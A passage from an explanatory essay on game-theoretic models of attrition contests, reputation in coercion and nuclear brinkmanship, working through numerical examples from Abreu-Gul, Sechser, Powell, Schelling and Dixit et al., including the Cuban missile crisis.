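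Suppose each side demands 0.6 and has a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate. Both discount the future at 10 per cent a year. If B concedes now, it gets the remaining 0.4. Waiting a year costs it about 0.04, which is 10 per cent of 0.4, and a win would bring an extra 0.2. B is therefore willing to wait only if A concedes at a rate of 0.04/0.2, or 20 per cent a year. With demands *a* and discount rates *r*, the general formula is

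λ<sub>A</sub> = *r*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>A</sub>)/(*a*<sub>A</sub> + *a*<sub>B</sub> − 1).

As in the random equilibrium of the classic model, each side concedes at a rate set by its rival's costs. The difference is that only flexible sides ever concede, so the concessions must stop at some point. At 20 per cent a year, it takes about 15 years for the chance that a side is still holding out to fall to 5 per cent, and by then only an obstinate side can be left. With both sides conceding at this rate, the mean delay is about 2.5 years. (This counts the contest as over at year 15. In one case in 400, both sides are obstinate and never settle.)

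Now suppose A becomes more patient and discounts at 5 per cent. A then loses only 0.02 a year by waiting, so B needs to concede at only 10 per cent a year to keep A waiting. A still concedes at 20 per cent. At these rates, all of A's flexible types would have conceded after 15 years and all of B's after 30, which can't happen in equilibrium. At year 15, B would know that A was obstinate, and a flexible B would concede immediately. A flexible A would foresee this and not concede just before year 15, even though these rates require it to.

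Both sides must therefore run out of flexible types at the same moment. This can happen only if B, the impatient side, concedes at the very start with some probability. B's chance of still holding out must start at about 22 per cent to fall to 5 per cent by year 15 at the slower rate, so B concedes at once with a probability of about 0.78. If B does not concede then, the chance that it is obstinate jumps from 5 to 22 per cent.

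After the start, the two rates add up to 30 per cent a year, so contests that continue past the start last about 3.3 years on average. Only 22 per cent of contests do, so the mean delay over all contests is about 0.74 years. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps, with B's discount rate held at 10 per cent.

| A's discount rate | Chance that B concedes at once | Mean delay, all contests | Mean delay, contests that survive the start |
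|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 9% | 26% | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 5% | 78% | 0.74 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.5% | 89% | 0.41 years | 3.9 years |

As predicted, the mean delay over all contests falls gradually as the gap in patience widens. Only the stronger side gains. When A's discount rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, a flexible A's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.56, while a flexible B's stays at 0.40.

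A small gap in patience has a larger effect when obstinacy is rarer. With discount rates of 5 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that each side is obstinate, B concedes at once 99 per cent of the time and the mean delay is about 12 days. If the two sides were equally patient, the mean delay would still be two and a half years.

Strength in the model depends on more than patience. A side is weaker if it demands more, because its rival then loses less by waiting for it to concede. If both sides discount at 10 per cent but A demands 0.7 and B demands 0.6, A concedes at once more than half the time. A side is also stronger if its rival thinks it more likely to be obstinate. In the main example, raising B's initial chance of obstinacy from 5 to 22 per cent would offset A's advantage in patience, and neither side would concede at the start.

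The link between inequality and delay also depends on the fixed demands of 0.6. Abreu and Gul let the sides choose among many possible demands, each of which some obstinate type might make. As obstinate types become rare, the sides choose demands that are almost compatible. With discount rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the patient side gets about two thirds of the pie and the impatient side one third. Two equally patient sides split it about evenly. Agreement comes quickly in both cases, so inequality affects the shares but hardly affects the delay. The prediction about duration therefore suits disputes where the prize is hard to divide or the sides have few positions to choose from.

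### Contests that never reach the record

Suppose a historian studies contests from the main example but finds records only of those in which neither side gave way at the start. The records cover every contest between equals but only 22 per cent of those between unequal sides. The recorded contests last 2.5 years on average between equals and 3.3 years between unequal sides. The historian would conclude that inequality makes contests about a third longer, but across all contests it makes them about 70 per cent shorter.

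This is a selection effect, which arises because contests settled at once rarely enter the record. It also distorts who appears to win. In recorded contests between unequal sides, the patient side concedes twice as fast as its rival and loses about two thirds of those that end in a concession. But it wins 85 per cent of all contests, including unrecorded ones.

How badly the effect misleads depends on which pairs the historian compares. In this example, a side's holding power (the extra 0.2 divided by its yearly cost of waiting) is 5 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and 10 years at 5 per cent. The unequal pair therefore has a combined total of 15 years, and the equal pair has only 10. The prediction calls for a comparison with an equal pair that has the same total, or 7.5 years each. Such a pair would take about 3.7 years on average, and the unequal pairs in the record look about 12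 per cent quicker. That is the right direction, but the true difference is about 80 per cent, so a historian who made this comparison would still miss most of it.

Longer records of the same kind would not help, because they would leave out the same contests. A researcher would need to start from every occasion when a contest could have begun, such as each renewal of a wage agreement, whether or not a strike followed. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter sees every contest from the start.

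### When only one side can be destroyed

*One-Sided Games in a War of Attrition* (Asako, 2015) studies contests in which one side may be forced out at any time and the other leaves only by choice. For example, a state fighting a terrorist group can destroy it without facing the same risk. In a price war between a chain and a small shop, only the shop has to worry that its bank will stop lending.

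Suppose the state gains 10 from victory and loses 1 for each year of fighting. If the group collapses at a rate of 20 per cent a year, another year of war brings the state an expected gain of about 2 and a loss of 1, so it will fight until the group surrenders or collapses. If the group knows this, the only equilibrium is for it to surrender at once. If the rate is only 5 per cent, fighting is not worthwhile for the state unless the group might surrender, and the model has several equilibria, much like the classic one.

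War becomes more likely if the state doesn't know how robust the group is. Suppose the state thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the group is fragile and collapses at a rate of 20 per cent a year, and a 20 per cent chance that it is robust and collapses at a rate of 2 per cent. At first, the state expects to gain by fighting. But the longer the group survives, the more likely it is to be robust, and after about nine years the state no longer expects another year of war to be worth the cost. It then gives in, although the group could never have defeated it. If victory is also worth 10 to the group and fighting costs it only 0.2 a year, even a fragile group will fight in the hope of lasting that long.

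The state gives in sooner if the group's costs rise. At a cost of 1 a year, almost half of the fragile groups surrender immediately. A group that fights on is therefore more likely to be robust, so the state gives up after five and a half years. At a cost of 2 a year, it gives up after three and a half.

Raising only the weaker side's costs therefore shortens the war. As the group's yearly cost rises from 0.2 to 1 and then to 2, the war's average length, by Asako's formulas, falls from about 5 years to 2.5 and then to 1.4. The group's chance of winning still rises slightly, from 30 to 34 per cent. Higher costs for the group shorten the war only if the group expects the state to lose patience. Asako also finds equilibria in which every group, robust or fragile, expects the state to fight on for too long and so surrenders at once.

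## Reputation and the weaker side's reasons to hold out

The fragile groups in Asako's model fight on because each year they survive makes them look more robust. Their reputation, meaning what others believe about them because of their past conduct, can win them a war that their actual strength would not. Reputation can also matter after a contest, so a side that expects to lose may resist anyway to make its rival hesitate before issuing another demand. Only this second motive depends on whether the sides expect to meet again.

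### Pretending to be rich

Huangfu, Ghosh and Liu (2023), in *Resource inequality in the war of attrition*, study rivals whose money can run out. Each side has either a large fund or a small one and knows only its own. The prize can't be divided, and both sides know what it is worth to each of them. A side with a small fund can fight on in the hope that its rival will think the fund is large. Unions have a similar motive when they advertise large strike funds before wage talks.

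If both funds were visible, the side with the smaller one would concede at once. If the funds were equal, one side, here B, would win because the model's rules let it last a moment longer than A, a small advantage that matters a great deal.

Suppose the prize is worth a year of fighting costs to each side and a poor side can fund only six months of fighting. As in the classic model, a poor side is willing to choose at random when to quit only if its rival concedes at a rate of 1 a year. At that rate, 39 per cent of rivals quit within six months. Every poor side has run out of money by then, so any side still fighting must be rich. If both are rich, A then gives way, because B can always last a moment longer.

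The figure of 61 per cent determines what happens at the start:

- If the chance that B is rich is above 61 per cent, there are too few poor Bs to make A's wait worthwhile, even if all of them give up within six months. A concedes at once, whether it is rich or poor.
- If both sides' chances are below 61 per cent, some poor As concede at once. Otherwise, many poor As would still be fighting when their money ran out, and poor Bs would simply wait for that moment. Poor As leave until 61 per cent of those remaining are rich.
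- If A's chance is above 61 per cent and B's is below, some poor Bs concede at once instead. The remaining Bs then look rich enough that even a rich A sometimes gives way later.

The table applies Huangfu and colleagues' formulas to pairs whose combined chance of being rich is always 90 per cent, so only the split between the two sides changes.

| Chance that A is rich | Chance that B is rich | Concession at the start | Average length of the war |
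|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | A, always | 0 |
| 30% | 60% | A, 51% of the time | 1.9 months |
| 45% | 45% | A, 26% of the time | 2.8 months |
| 60% | 30% | A, 1% of the time | 3.8 months |
| 70% | 20% | B, 67% of the time | 1.3 months |
| 80% | 10% | B, 84% of the time | 0.6 months |

Greater inequality makes the average war a third longer between the third and fourth rows of the table, as A's chance of being rich rises from 45 to 60 per cent and B's falls from 45 to 30. Fewer poor As give up at the start, so almost every contest turns into a fight. Once A's chance passes 61 per cent, poor Bs begin giving up at the start and the average length falls sharply. Inequality in B's favour only shortens the war.

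This reversal is less dramatic than it looks. B wins when the funds are equal, so the sides in the third row are not evenly matched, and A's extra chance of being rich offsets B's advantage. If that advantage counts as power, the longest war in the table is between the best-matched sides, as predicted, although comparing only the funds would suggest the opposite.

The length of the war also depends on the size of the small fund. Suppose each side has a 45 per cent chance of being rich. The average war lasts 1.4 months if a small fund lasts three months, 2.8 months if it lasts six, and 4.4 months if it lasts nine. If a small fund lasts ten months, there is no war. For A to wait ten months, 57 per cent of Bs would have to give up in that time, but only 55 per cent are poor. So as small funds shrink from ten months and the gap between rich and poor widens, war first becomes possible and then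 becomes shorter.

Hiding the funds can also make the results more unequal than the funds are. In the table's first row, A has the larger fund in 6 per cent of contests but wins none of them.

The model has another kind of equilibrium, in which B concedes at its first opportunity whether it is rich or poor, because A would think any B that fought was probably poor. Huangfu and colleagues exclude it by assuming that A takes unexpected resistance as a sign of wealth, since a rich side has more to gain from resisting. This is reasonable, but it means they assume part of the reward for looking rich.

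The pattern is similar when there are many possible fund sizes instead of two. A side with a fund below some cutoff may quit while it still has money, and a side above the cutoff fights until its fund is empty. Real contests of this kind could therefore end in either voluntary concession or exhaustion, and an outsider could not always tell which.

### Fighting now to avoid later fights

Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) is the classic account of reputation across contests. It builds on the economist Reinhard Selten's puzzle about a chain with shops in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war, and in any single town it would rather share.

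Suppose there are ten towns. In the tenth, the chain has no future rivals to deter, so it shares the market. The ninth rival can foresee this and knows that a price war in its own town would not deter the tenth rival, so it expects the chain to share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters. Selten called this a paradox because a real chain would surely fight early on.

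Kreps and Wilson resolve the paradox by adding a small chance that the chain is an obstinate type. Suppose this chance is 10 per cent and a rival would lose as much in a price war as it would gain by entering peacefully. With *n* towns left, a rival stays out if the chance is above (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>. This threshold is 6.25 per cent with four towns left, so the first seven rivals stay out. It rises to 12.5 per cent with three left, so the eighth rival enters. If an earlier rival did enter, even a flexible chain would fight, because sharing the market would reveal that it was flexible and all the later rivals would then enter.

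Here, reputation helps the stronger side and makes contests rarer. The chain gains because it has ten markets to protect, while each rival has only one to win. A small state can be in the chain's position if its large neighbour may come back with new demands, because giving way in the first dispute would affect the later ones. Reputation helps whichever side has more to lose in later contests, which need not be the weaker one.

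Both sides may want the same reputation. In Barbieri and Serena's *All-in Fighting*, players fight a series of battles, and each may be a type that always fights with full effort. Rational players imitate this type in the early battles to intimidate later opponents. A rational player benefits from this reputation only if no rival shares it, so the rivals can end up in a war of attrition over it. Concern about the future then prolongs the fighting on both sides.

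### Goliath's curse

Compellent threats, which demand that a target do something or give something up, often fail even though challengers usually make them against much weaker states (Sechser 2010, *Goliath's Curse*). Sechser attributes this to the target's concern for its reputation. A strong challenger cannot credibly promise to stop at one demand, and a target that yields now may look like an easy victim later. The target may therefore fight a war it expects to lose.

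Under this argument, a strong challenger that knows the target's reputation cost can still succeed by asking for less or offering something in return. Suppose a target holds land worth 100. The challenger has a 70 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war, which would cost each side 20. Fighting is worth 10 to the target (30 less the cost of 20) and 50 to the challenger. If nothing else were at stake, the target would give up land worth up to 90 to avoid war.

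Now suppose conceding would also cost the target 15 through later demands. It will then give up no more than 75. A challenger that knows this can demand 75, or demand 85 and pay 10 in return. A challenger that thinks the reputation cost is only 5 will demand 85 and pay nothing, and the target will fight. If the reputation cost were above 40, no demand in this example would suit both sides, even if the challenger knew the exact figure.

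Sechser argues that military strength makes this mistake more likely because it adds to the challenger's information problems. Strength could do this by widening the range of demands the challenger might make later. If the challenger could barely enforce one demand, the target risks little by gaining a reputation for giving in, and the challenger can easily estimate that risk. The risk is much larger when the challenger could return many times, and the challenger's estimate of it can be much further off.

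Sechser's main illustration in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* is the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. Stalin wanted a naval base at Hanko, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a change to the border near Leningrad to protect the city against a German attack. He also wanted to avoid a war that might distract the Soviet army or bring in other powers. Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and asked which islands the Finns might give up. The Finns saw that this was an attempt to discover their limits and did not answer. Stalin reduced some of his demands but passed up several chances to accept a counteroffer.

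The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939. Finland held out for more than three months, then gave up more territory than Stalin had originally demanded. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. The case fits a strong challenger misjudging a weak target, but it does not show that Finland resisted to protect its reputation. Finland may have resisted because the land was vital to its defence, or because it overestimated its chances.

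The same chapter gives a separate reason why a stronger challenger's threats can fail. As in Powell's model, a stronger challenger demands more, and Sechser argues that it also accepts a greater risk of refusal. In the example without a reputation cost, suppose the challenger knows only that war would cost the target between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely. If the challenger's own cost is 20, its best demand is 80, and the target refuses 25 per cent of the time. If the challenger's cost falls to 4, a refusal hurts it less, so its best demand rises to 88 and the target refuses 45 per cent of the time.

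Sechser's model also implies that threats succeed more often against targets the challenger believes are highly resolved, because the challenger demands less of them. Researchers can therefore infer little about targets' resolve from a record of successful threats unless it also includes the size of the demands.

Threats may increase the target's resolve. *Coercion and Provocation* explains this through reputation and honour, since backing down under threat can be more humiliating than making the same concession freely. It also considers simpler explanations, such as that a threat reveals something about the challenger's character or abilities. If a threat shows that the challenger is more aggressive than the target had thought, the target may resist out of fear of what comes next rather than concern for honour.

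### The record of threats

Sechser's 2011 catalogue, *Militarized Compellent Threats*, covers 1918 to 2001. In a separate statistical study in 2016, he found that targets were more likely to resist if the challenger was close by, had attacked them before or could easily project military power. All three conditions make further demands more likely. They could also make the threat more believable, which should encourage the target to give in, so doubts about the threat do not easily explain the finding. But Sechser acknowledges that his data cannot directly show that fear of future demands caused the resistance.

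The United States has a poor record of coercion despite its military power. Robert Art and Patrick Cronin examined 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy in 2003 and found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes. Phil Haun, in *Coercion, Survival, and War* (2015), attributes American failures to the size of the demands, which often include regime change or the surrender of valuable homeland territory. A government facing a demand for regime change would lose everything by complying, so reputation isn't needed to explain its resistance.

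Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain offers another explanation in *Cheap Threats* (2016). Drones, contractors and a volunteer army have made force cheaper for the United States, so threatening to use it no longer shows much determination. She examines 19 American threats and finds that 55 per cent of those made during the Cold War succeeded, compared with 25 per cent of those made afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, disputes three of the six Cold War successes. One was a supposed nuclear threat to China in 1953, but there is no evidence that it reached Chinese officials. If all three were failures, the Cold War success rate would be 27 per cent, almost the same as the later rate.

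Sechser also asks why a target would doubt the staying power of a country that can fight with little sacrifice, and he finds an answer in Chamberlain's own cases. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi expected the United States to bomb for a while and then leave, because a long ground war would still have required great sacrifice. The United States had less of an advantage in holding power than it had in the air. On this reading, some of the targets that resisted threats were not weaker in holding power, which is the kind of strength that matters for the prediction.

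All these studies measure whether threats succeed, not how long crises last. Iraq refused American demands to leave Kuwait in 1990 and 1991, but American forces then expelled its army in six weeks of combat. Other threats can succeed only after months of bargaining. The evidence therefore supports the claim that weak states often refuse strong ones, but it does not show whether their contests last longer than those between equals.

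### Can a strong side promise to stop?

A target has no reason to comply with a demand unless complying changes what happens to it. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that coercion therefore needs both a believable threat that the challenger will punish refusal and a believable assurance that it will leave the target alone after compliance. Greater power makes the threat more believable and the assurance less so, because a challenger that would probably win a war has less reason to stop at one demand.

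They also disagree with Sechser about why targets resist. In his account, the target hopes that its toughness will deter later demands. They think the target may expect those demands whatever it does, in which case it gains nothing by conceding and keeps what it has for as long as it can. If Sechser is right, a challenger might succeed by keeping a concession secret, so that the target does not look weak to others. If the target expects more demands from this challenger anyway, secrecy won't help, and the challenger has to show that it will stop making demands.

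Two historical examples suggest how assurances from a stronger side might work. After defeating Austria and France, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck took no Austrian territory and made treaties intended to convince other powers that Germany wanted no further changes. In 2003, Gaddafi sought and received American assurances against regime change before dismantling Libya's nuclear programme. The United States joined a military intervention against him in 2011, which probably makes similar assurances harder for other governments to believe.

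To test the argument, Cebul and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents acted as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands, and threatened to put pressure on American forces if the United States refused. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily superior in the region. They also varied whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam about other islands or had pressed Vietnam for more concessions.

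The table gives the average effect of each change, before adjusting for respondents' backgrounds. The first two measures used a five-point scale and the last a four-point scale.

| | Chinese military superiority | Chinese record of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat | +0.40 | no clear effect |
| Belief in China's assurance | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Resolve to resist | −0.18 | −0.29 |

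A record of restraint, even a single kept agreement, made China's assurance more believable without weakening its threat, and respondents became about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Power also affected assurances in the direction Cebul and colleagues had predicted, but only about half as much as it affected threats. On balance, Chinese superiority made respondents more willing to give in.

The experiment therefore supports the mechanism behind Goliath's curse but does not reproduce the curse. The typical respondent thought China about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat much more convincing. Cebul and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the balance could change if the threat were already beyond doubt, because more power would then mainly weaken the assurance.

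The effects were also modest. The record of restraint alone accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in resolve, and members of the public giving advice about an imaginary crisis may not behave like governments in a real one. Cebul and colleagues expect leaders to think further ahead and so care more about future demands, and found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers. Like the historical records, the study measured a single choice to accept or resist, not how long anyone would hold out.

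### When reputation reverses the prediction

A side that fears later demands has more to lose by conceding. Holding power depends partly on stakes, so this fear can change which side is stronger. Suppose a large state can hold out for 10 years. A small state is defending land worth 10 and loses 2 a year in the contest, so it would hold out for 5 years. If the small state expects conceding to lead to further losses of 8, it would hold out for 9 years, and the sides would be almost equal. If it expects further losses of 20, it would hold out for 15 years and be the stronger side.

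The contest was long because the sides were nearly equal in holding power, so an observer who compared armies or budgets would wrongly conclude that the prediction had failed. But if the small state's reserves last only 5 years, its fear of later demands cannot make the contest last longer than that.

Hidden information can make unequal power lengthen a contest, even when the observer counts the stakes correctly. The large state can see the small state's army but has to guess how much the small state fears the next demand. If it guesses too low, it will wait for a concession that does not come. Hidden reserves can have the same effect. In Huangfu, Ghosh and Liu's model, moderate inequality lengthens the contest only while each side can hope to pass for rich. When one side is very likely to be rich, or when each can see the other's fund, pretending stops being worthwhile and the contest ends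 quickly.

Reputation across contests matters most when the challenger is likely to return and the next dispute will resemble the present one, because a concession then reveals more about what the target would give up next time. It matters little if the dispute is the last of its kind, or if the challenger has a record of stopping or knows the target's fears well enough to reduce its demand. Reputation can also support the prediction, because a strong state bargaining with many small ones has its own reasons not to give way in any single dispute, and the small states may concede sooner if they know this.

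## Brinkmanship as a shared risk of disaster

In brinkmanship, rivals share a risk of disaster instead of suffering steady losses. The classic case is nuclear war. It would be so bad for both sides that neither would start one over an island or a missile base, so a plain threat to do so is hard to believe.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) explains how such a war can still serve as a threat. If one person in a small boat threatens to capsize it and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it may capsize even though he doesn't want it to, so he only has to be willing to risk disaster rather than cause it deliberately.

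Schelling calls brinkmanship a threat that leaves something to chance. He describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, with the two rivals roped together on it. Neither would jump, but either can move to where both might slip. In a real crisis, the chance comes from false alarms, misread orders and officers acting on delegated authority, so even careful leaders can't be sure what their own side will do.

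The risk has to be large enough to make the rival give way but small enough for the threatener to accept. Suppose B gains 10 if it defies A and nothing goes wrong, gets 0 if it gives way, and loses 40 in a disaster. At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, B's expected payoff from defying A is the same as from giving way (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0), so A's threat must carry a risk slightly above 20 per cent to make B give way.

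Suppose A gains 10 if B complies, gets 0 if B defies A without a disaster, and loses 90 in a disaster. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that B will defy any threat, perhaps because A has misjudged B. A threat of certain disaster is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90, or −10, which is worse than making no threat. A threat that carries a 21 per cent risk of disaster if B defies it is worth about 4. If that risk is above 44 per cent, A would do better making no threat.

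Military weakness can be a reason to use brinkmanship. Schelling argues that the side in danger of losing a limited war has the most reason to raise the risk of a larger one. Its army may be too small to win but large enough to make the fighting dangerous for both sides. Raising the risk doesn't guarantee success, because the rival may wait for the weaker side to lose its nerve, but it gives the weaker side a chance to avoid a defeat it would otherwise suffer.

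### Critical risk

B's figure of 20 per cent is its critical risk, the highest chance of disaster it would accept for the sake of winning instead of conceding:

critical risk = (win − concede) / (win − disaster).

B's critical risk is 10/50, or 20 per cent. For A, which would lose 90 in a disaster, it is 10/100, or 10 per cent. Critical risk measures resolve, and it depends on how bad conceding would be as well as how bad a disaster would be. If A would lose 10 by conceding, because it expects further demands, its critical risk doubles to 20 per cent. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, gave the idea a firmer basis in game theory by modelling a crisis between states with incomplete information.

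If both sides know these figures, A may concede at once, because B can take a step that carries a 15 per cent risk and A would not match it. But this contest also has a random equilibrium like that of the classic war of attrition. Suppose the crisis carries a steady 2 per cent risk of disaster a month. A disaster would cost A nine times what a win would bring, so A is willing to wait only if B concedes at nine times the rate of disaster, or 18 per cent a month. By the same reasoning, A concedes at 8 per cent a month. The table compares this pair with two equal pairs.

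| A's critical risk | B's critical risk | Average length | Chance of disaster | B's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.6 months | 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 20% | 3.6 months | 7% | 29% |
| 15% | 15% | 4.1 months | 8% | 46% |

Making B more resolute lengthens the crisis, as the first two rows show. The unequal pair still finishes sooner than the equal pair with the same total, so the prediction holds for that comparison. Perversely, the more resolute side again usually loses.

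In this equilibrium, the chance that a crisis ends in disaster doesn't depend on the monthly risk. If that risk doubled to 4 per cent, both sides would concede twice as fast and the average crisis would be half as long, but 7 per cent of crises between the unequal pair would still end in disaster.

### Why past danger does not count

At 2 per cent a month, the chance of a disaster within six months is 11 per cent, which is more than A's critical risk. But if those six months pass safely, A has no more reason to give up than it had on the first day, because the prize and the possible disaster are the same. The risk it has already survived is sunk, like wages already lost in a strike.

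A's choice depends on how the danger ahead compares with the chance that B will concede. If A puts the chance of B conceding next month at 30 per cent, waiting brings an expected gain of about 3 and an expected loss of 1.8, so A waits. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the expected gain is about 1, so A should concede, even on the first day.

A side can therefore end up running a far greater risk than it would have accepted as a single gamble. If A wrongly expects, every month for two years, that B will give way the next month, it will have run a 38 per cent risk of disaster through decisions that each looked reasonable.

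Surviving a crisis is also weak evidence that it was safe. Schelling compares a government that has come through a crisis unharmed to someone who has survived one round of Russian roulette and has little reason to think the game is safe. Suppose a player thinks a six-chamber revolver is equally likely to hold one bullet or none. After one harmless pull of the trigger, the probability that it was loaded falls only from 50 to 45 per cent.

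### When neither side knows the other's resolve

*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) models a crisis as two states bargaining in turns, each unsure of the other's resolve. A state can give way or escalate, and escalation raises the risk that events will get out of control. The crisis ends when a state gives way or the disaster happens. Powell concludes that it is misleading to call brinkmanship a contest of resolve, because the more resolute state may lose.

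In a simplified example, A and B have critical risks of 10 and 20 per cent, as before. A opens the crisis with a step that carries a 1 per cent risk. B can give way or take a step that carries a 15 per cent risk, which A would then have to match or give way. A would give way, because 15 per cent is above its critical risk. But B doesn't know A's critical risk and thinks there is an even chance that A is fanatical and would match the step.

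Even if B could then withdraw without further danger, escalating would be worth 0.85 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.15 × 40, or about −1.8. B therefore gives way, although it is twice as resolute as A.

The crisis ends after one step whether or not A is really the less resolute side, because B cannot see the difference. If B could see it, the effect on the crisis's duration would depend on when B saw it. If everyone knew A's limit from the start, A would not begin the crisis. If B discovered the limit after A's first step, escalating would be worth 2.5, so B would escalate, and the crisis would last longer and carry a further 15 per cent risk of disaster. This fits another of Powell's findings, that reducing misperception may destabilise a crisis.

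Powell also finds that a state can become *less* likely to prevail as its own resolve increases, and can even end up worse off. The first two rows of the table above show a simple case of greater resolve lowering a state's chance of prevailing, although both sides in that case know each other's payoffs.

These results show only what *may* happen, so they don't imply that resolve is a handicap in general. They depend on what each side believes as much as on what it would really accept.

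### Military power and the risk it brings

Military strength has almost no role in these models, because even a weak state can raise the shared risk of disaster. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, says that this is largely an assumption and that it fits some crises badly. Leaders have sometimes had to choose between more power and less risk, because sending a larger force makes winning a local fight more likely but also makes the crisis harder to control.

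In an invented example, A can send one of three forces to take land from B. Winning the land is still worth 10 to A, and A would lose 90 in a disaster. B can respond by raising the shared risk, but only as far as the situation allows.

| A's force | A's chance of local victory | Highest risk B can create | Highest risk A will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Medium | 60% | 5% | 6.3% |
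| Large | 90% | 20% | 9.1% |

The large force is the most likely to win, but it lets B raise the risk above A's limit of 9.1 per cent, and a B with a critical risk of 20 per cent might well do so. A would then have to withdraw. With the medium force, B cannot raise the risk as far as A's limit, so A can stay. If A were confident that B would accept a risk of no more than 5 per cent, it would send the large force.

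Powell's main result has the same form. The more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side, the less military power the challenger uses. According to a summary of a talk by Powell published by Columbia University's Saltzman Institute, when it is uncertain which side is more resolute, the challenger may instead use a great deal of power, and both sides run a high risk of losing control.

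A gap in military strength therefore affects how long a contest lasts only to the extent that the stronger side dares to use its advantage. A challenger facing a resolute defender may hold back much of its army, and the fight that follows may be slow and small despite a large gap in total strength. A challenger that thinks its rival irresolute can use enough force to finish quickly. These claims about duration are inferred from the 2015 model, which covers the choice of force and risk but not time.

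The model also accounts for what strategists call the stability-instability paradox. Powell finds that if each additional battalion adds more risk than before, serious conflict becomes less likely but minor conflict becomes more likely. Large attacks become less attractive, and small attacks become safer because the defender is less likely to respond with a large one.

More force can also lower the overall risk, however, if it shortens the war. A conventional war that carries a 4 per cent monthly risk of nuclear escalation and lasts six months has a 22 per cent chance of ending in disaster. A larger attack that doubles the monthly risk but ends the war in one month has an 8 per cent chance. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* studies this kind of war, in which states fight with conventional weapons and may slide by accident into a nuclear exchange. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues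 that a conventional threat against a nuclear-armed rival works only if the challenger has a military option that can succeed without reaching the level of escalation it wants to avoid. If it has one, military superiority can be an advantage in a nuclear crisis.

### Thirteen days in October 1962

In 1962, the Soviet Union secretly began placing about 40 nuclear missiles in Cuba. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 and 15 October. For almost a week, President Kennedy and his advisers secretly debated an air strike, an invasion and a blockade. On 22 October, he announced a blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdraw the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October.

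Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) argue in *We haven't got but one more day* that the blockade worked as a threat that left something to chance. On 27 October alone, a Soviet commander in Cuba read his orders too broadly and shot down an American plane, and the crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo at the American ships that had challenged it. Neither leader had ordered these actions or could be sure of preventing similar ones.

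The model is a dynamic game of Chicken with 13 steps, one for each day of the crisis from 16 October. A side's payoff is 1 if it wins and −1 if it concedes. Each side's loss in a nuclear war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and only that side knows the figure. A side that would lose less than 1 in a war never concedes, so each side has a 10 per cent chance of being an obstinate type.

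Each day, both sides choose whether to concede. If neither does, war breaks out with a probability that rises from 1 per cent on the first day to 100 per cent on the last, when an American attack would have been imminent. Dixit and colleagues work backwards from that day to find how large a side's loss must be for it to concede on each earlier day. The daily probabilities are informed guesses, based partly on Kennedy's estimate of a 20 per cent chance of war on the day the blockade began.

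The table gives some of their figures. The last column follows from them by multiplication.

| Date in October | Chance of war if neither side concedes | A side concedes if its loss in a war exceeds | Chance that the crisis reaches this day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 9.9 | 100% |
| 19 | 5% | 6.9 | 59% |
| 22 | 10% | 4.3 | 20% |
| 24 | 20% | 2.9 | 7% |
| 26 | 50% | 1.8 | 2% |
| 27 | 75% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
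| 28 | 100% | 1.2 | 0.1% |

Dixit and colleagues estimate that a crisis that reached 27 October had a nearly 50 per cent risk of disaster that day. They put the cumulative risk over all 13 days at nearly 60 per cent, but that figure seems to be wrong, because their running total appears to weight each day's risk by the chance of getting through only the previous day rather than all the previous days. With this corrected, their daily figures give a total of about 16 per cent, because most crises in the model end in an early concession, before the dangerous days. For a crisis still unresolved on 22 October, the remaining risk is about 27 per cent.

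In the model, fewer than one crisis in a thousand lasts as long as the Cuban missile crisis did. Dixit and colleagues suggest that both sides must have been very hard-line, or that they underestimated the danger until the last two days. Another possible reason is that the count of days starts too early. The Soviet leaders did not know until 22 October that Kennedy had found the missiles, so during the first six days neither side could yet be waiting for the other to give way.

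The model can't show whether inequality shortens brinkmanship, because it gives both sides the same prize, the same penalty for conceding and the same range of possible losses. Dixit and colleagues leave differences between the sides to future work.

The historical record they assemble does suggest that a side which has already decided to concede can prolong a dangerous crisis by haggling over the terms, a cause of delay that the model leaves out. The Soviet leadership decided on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war, and by 25 October it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. It held on for three more days to look for a better deal, and the Americans knew none of this.

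### Did American superiority settle the crisis?

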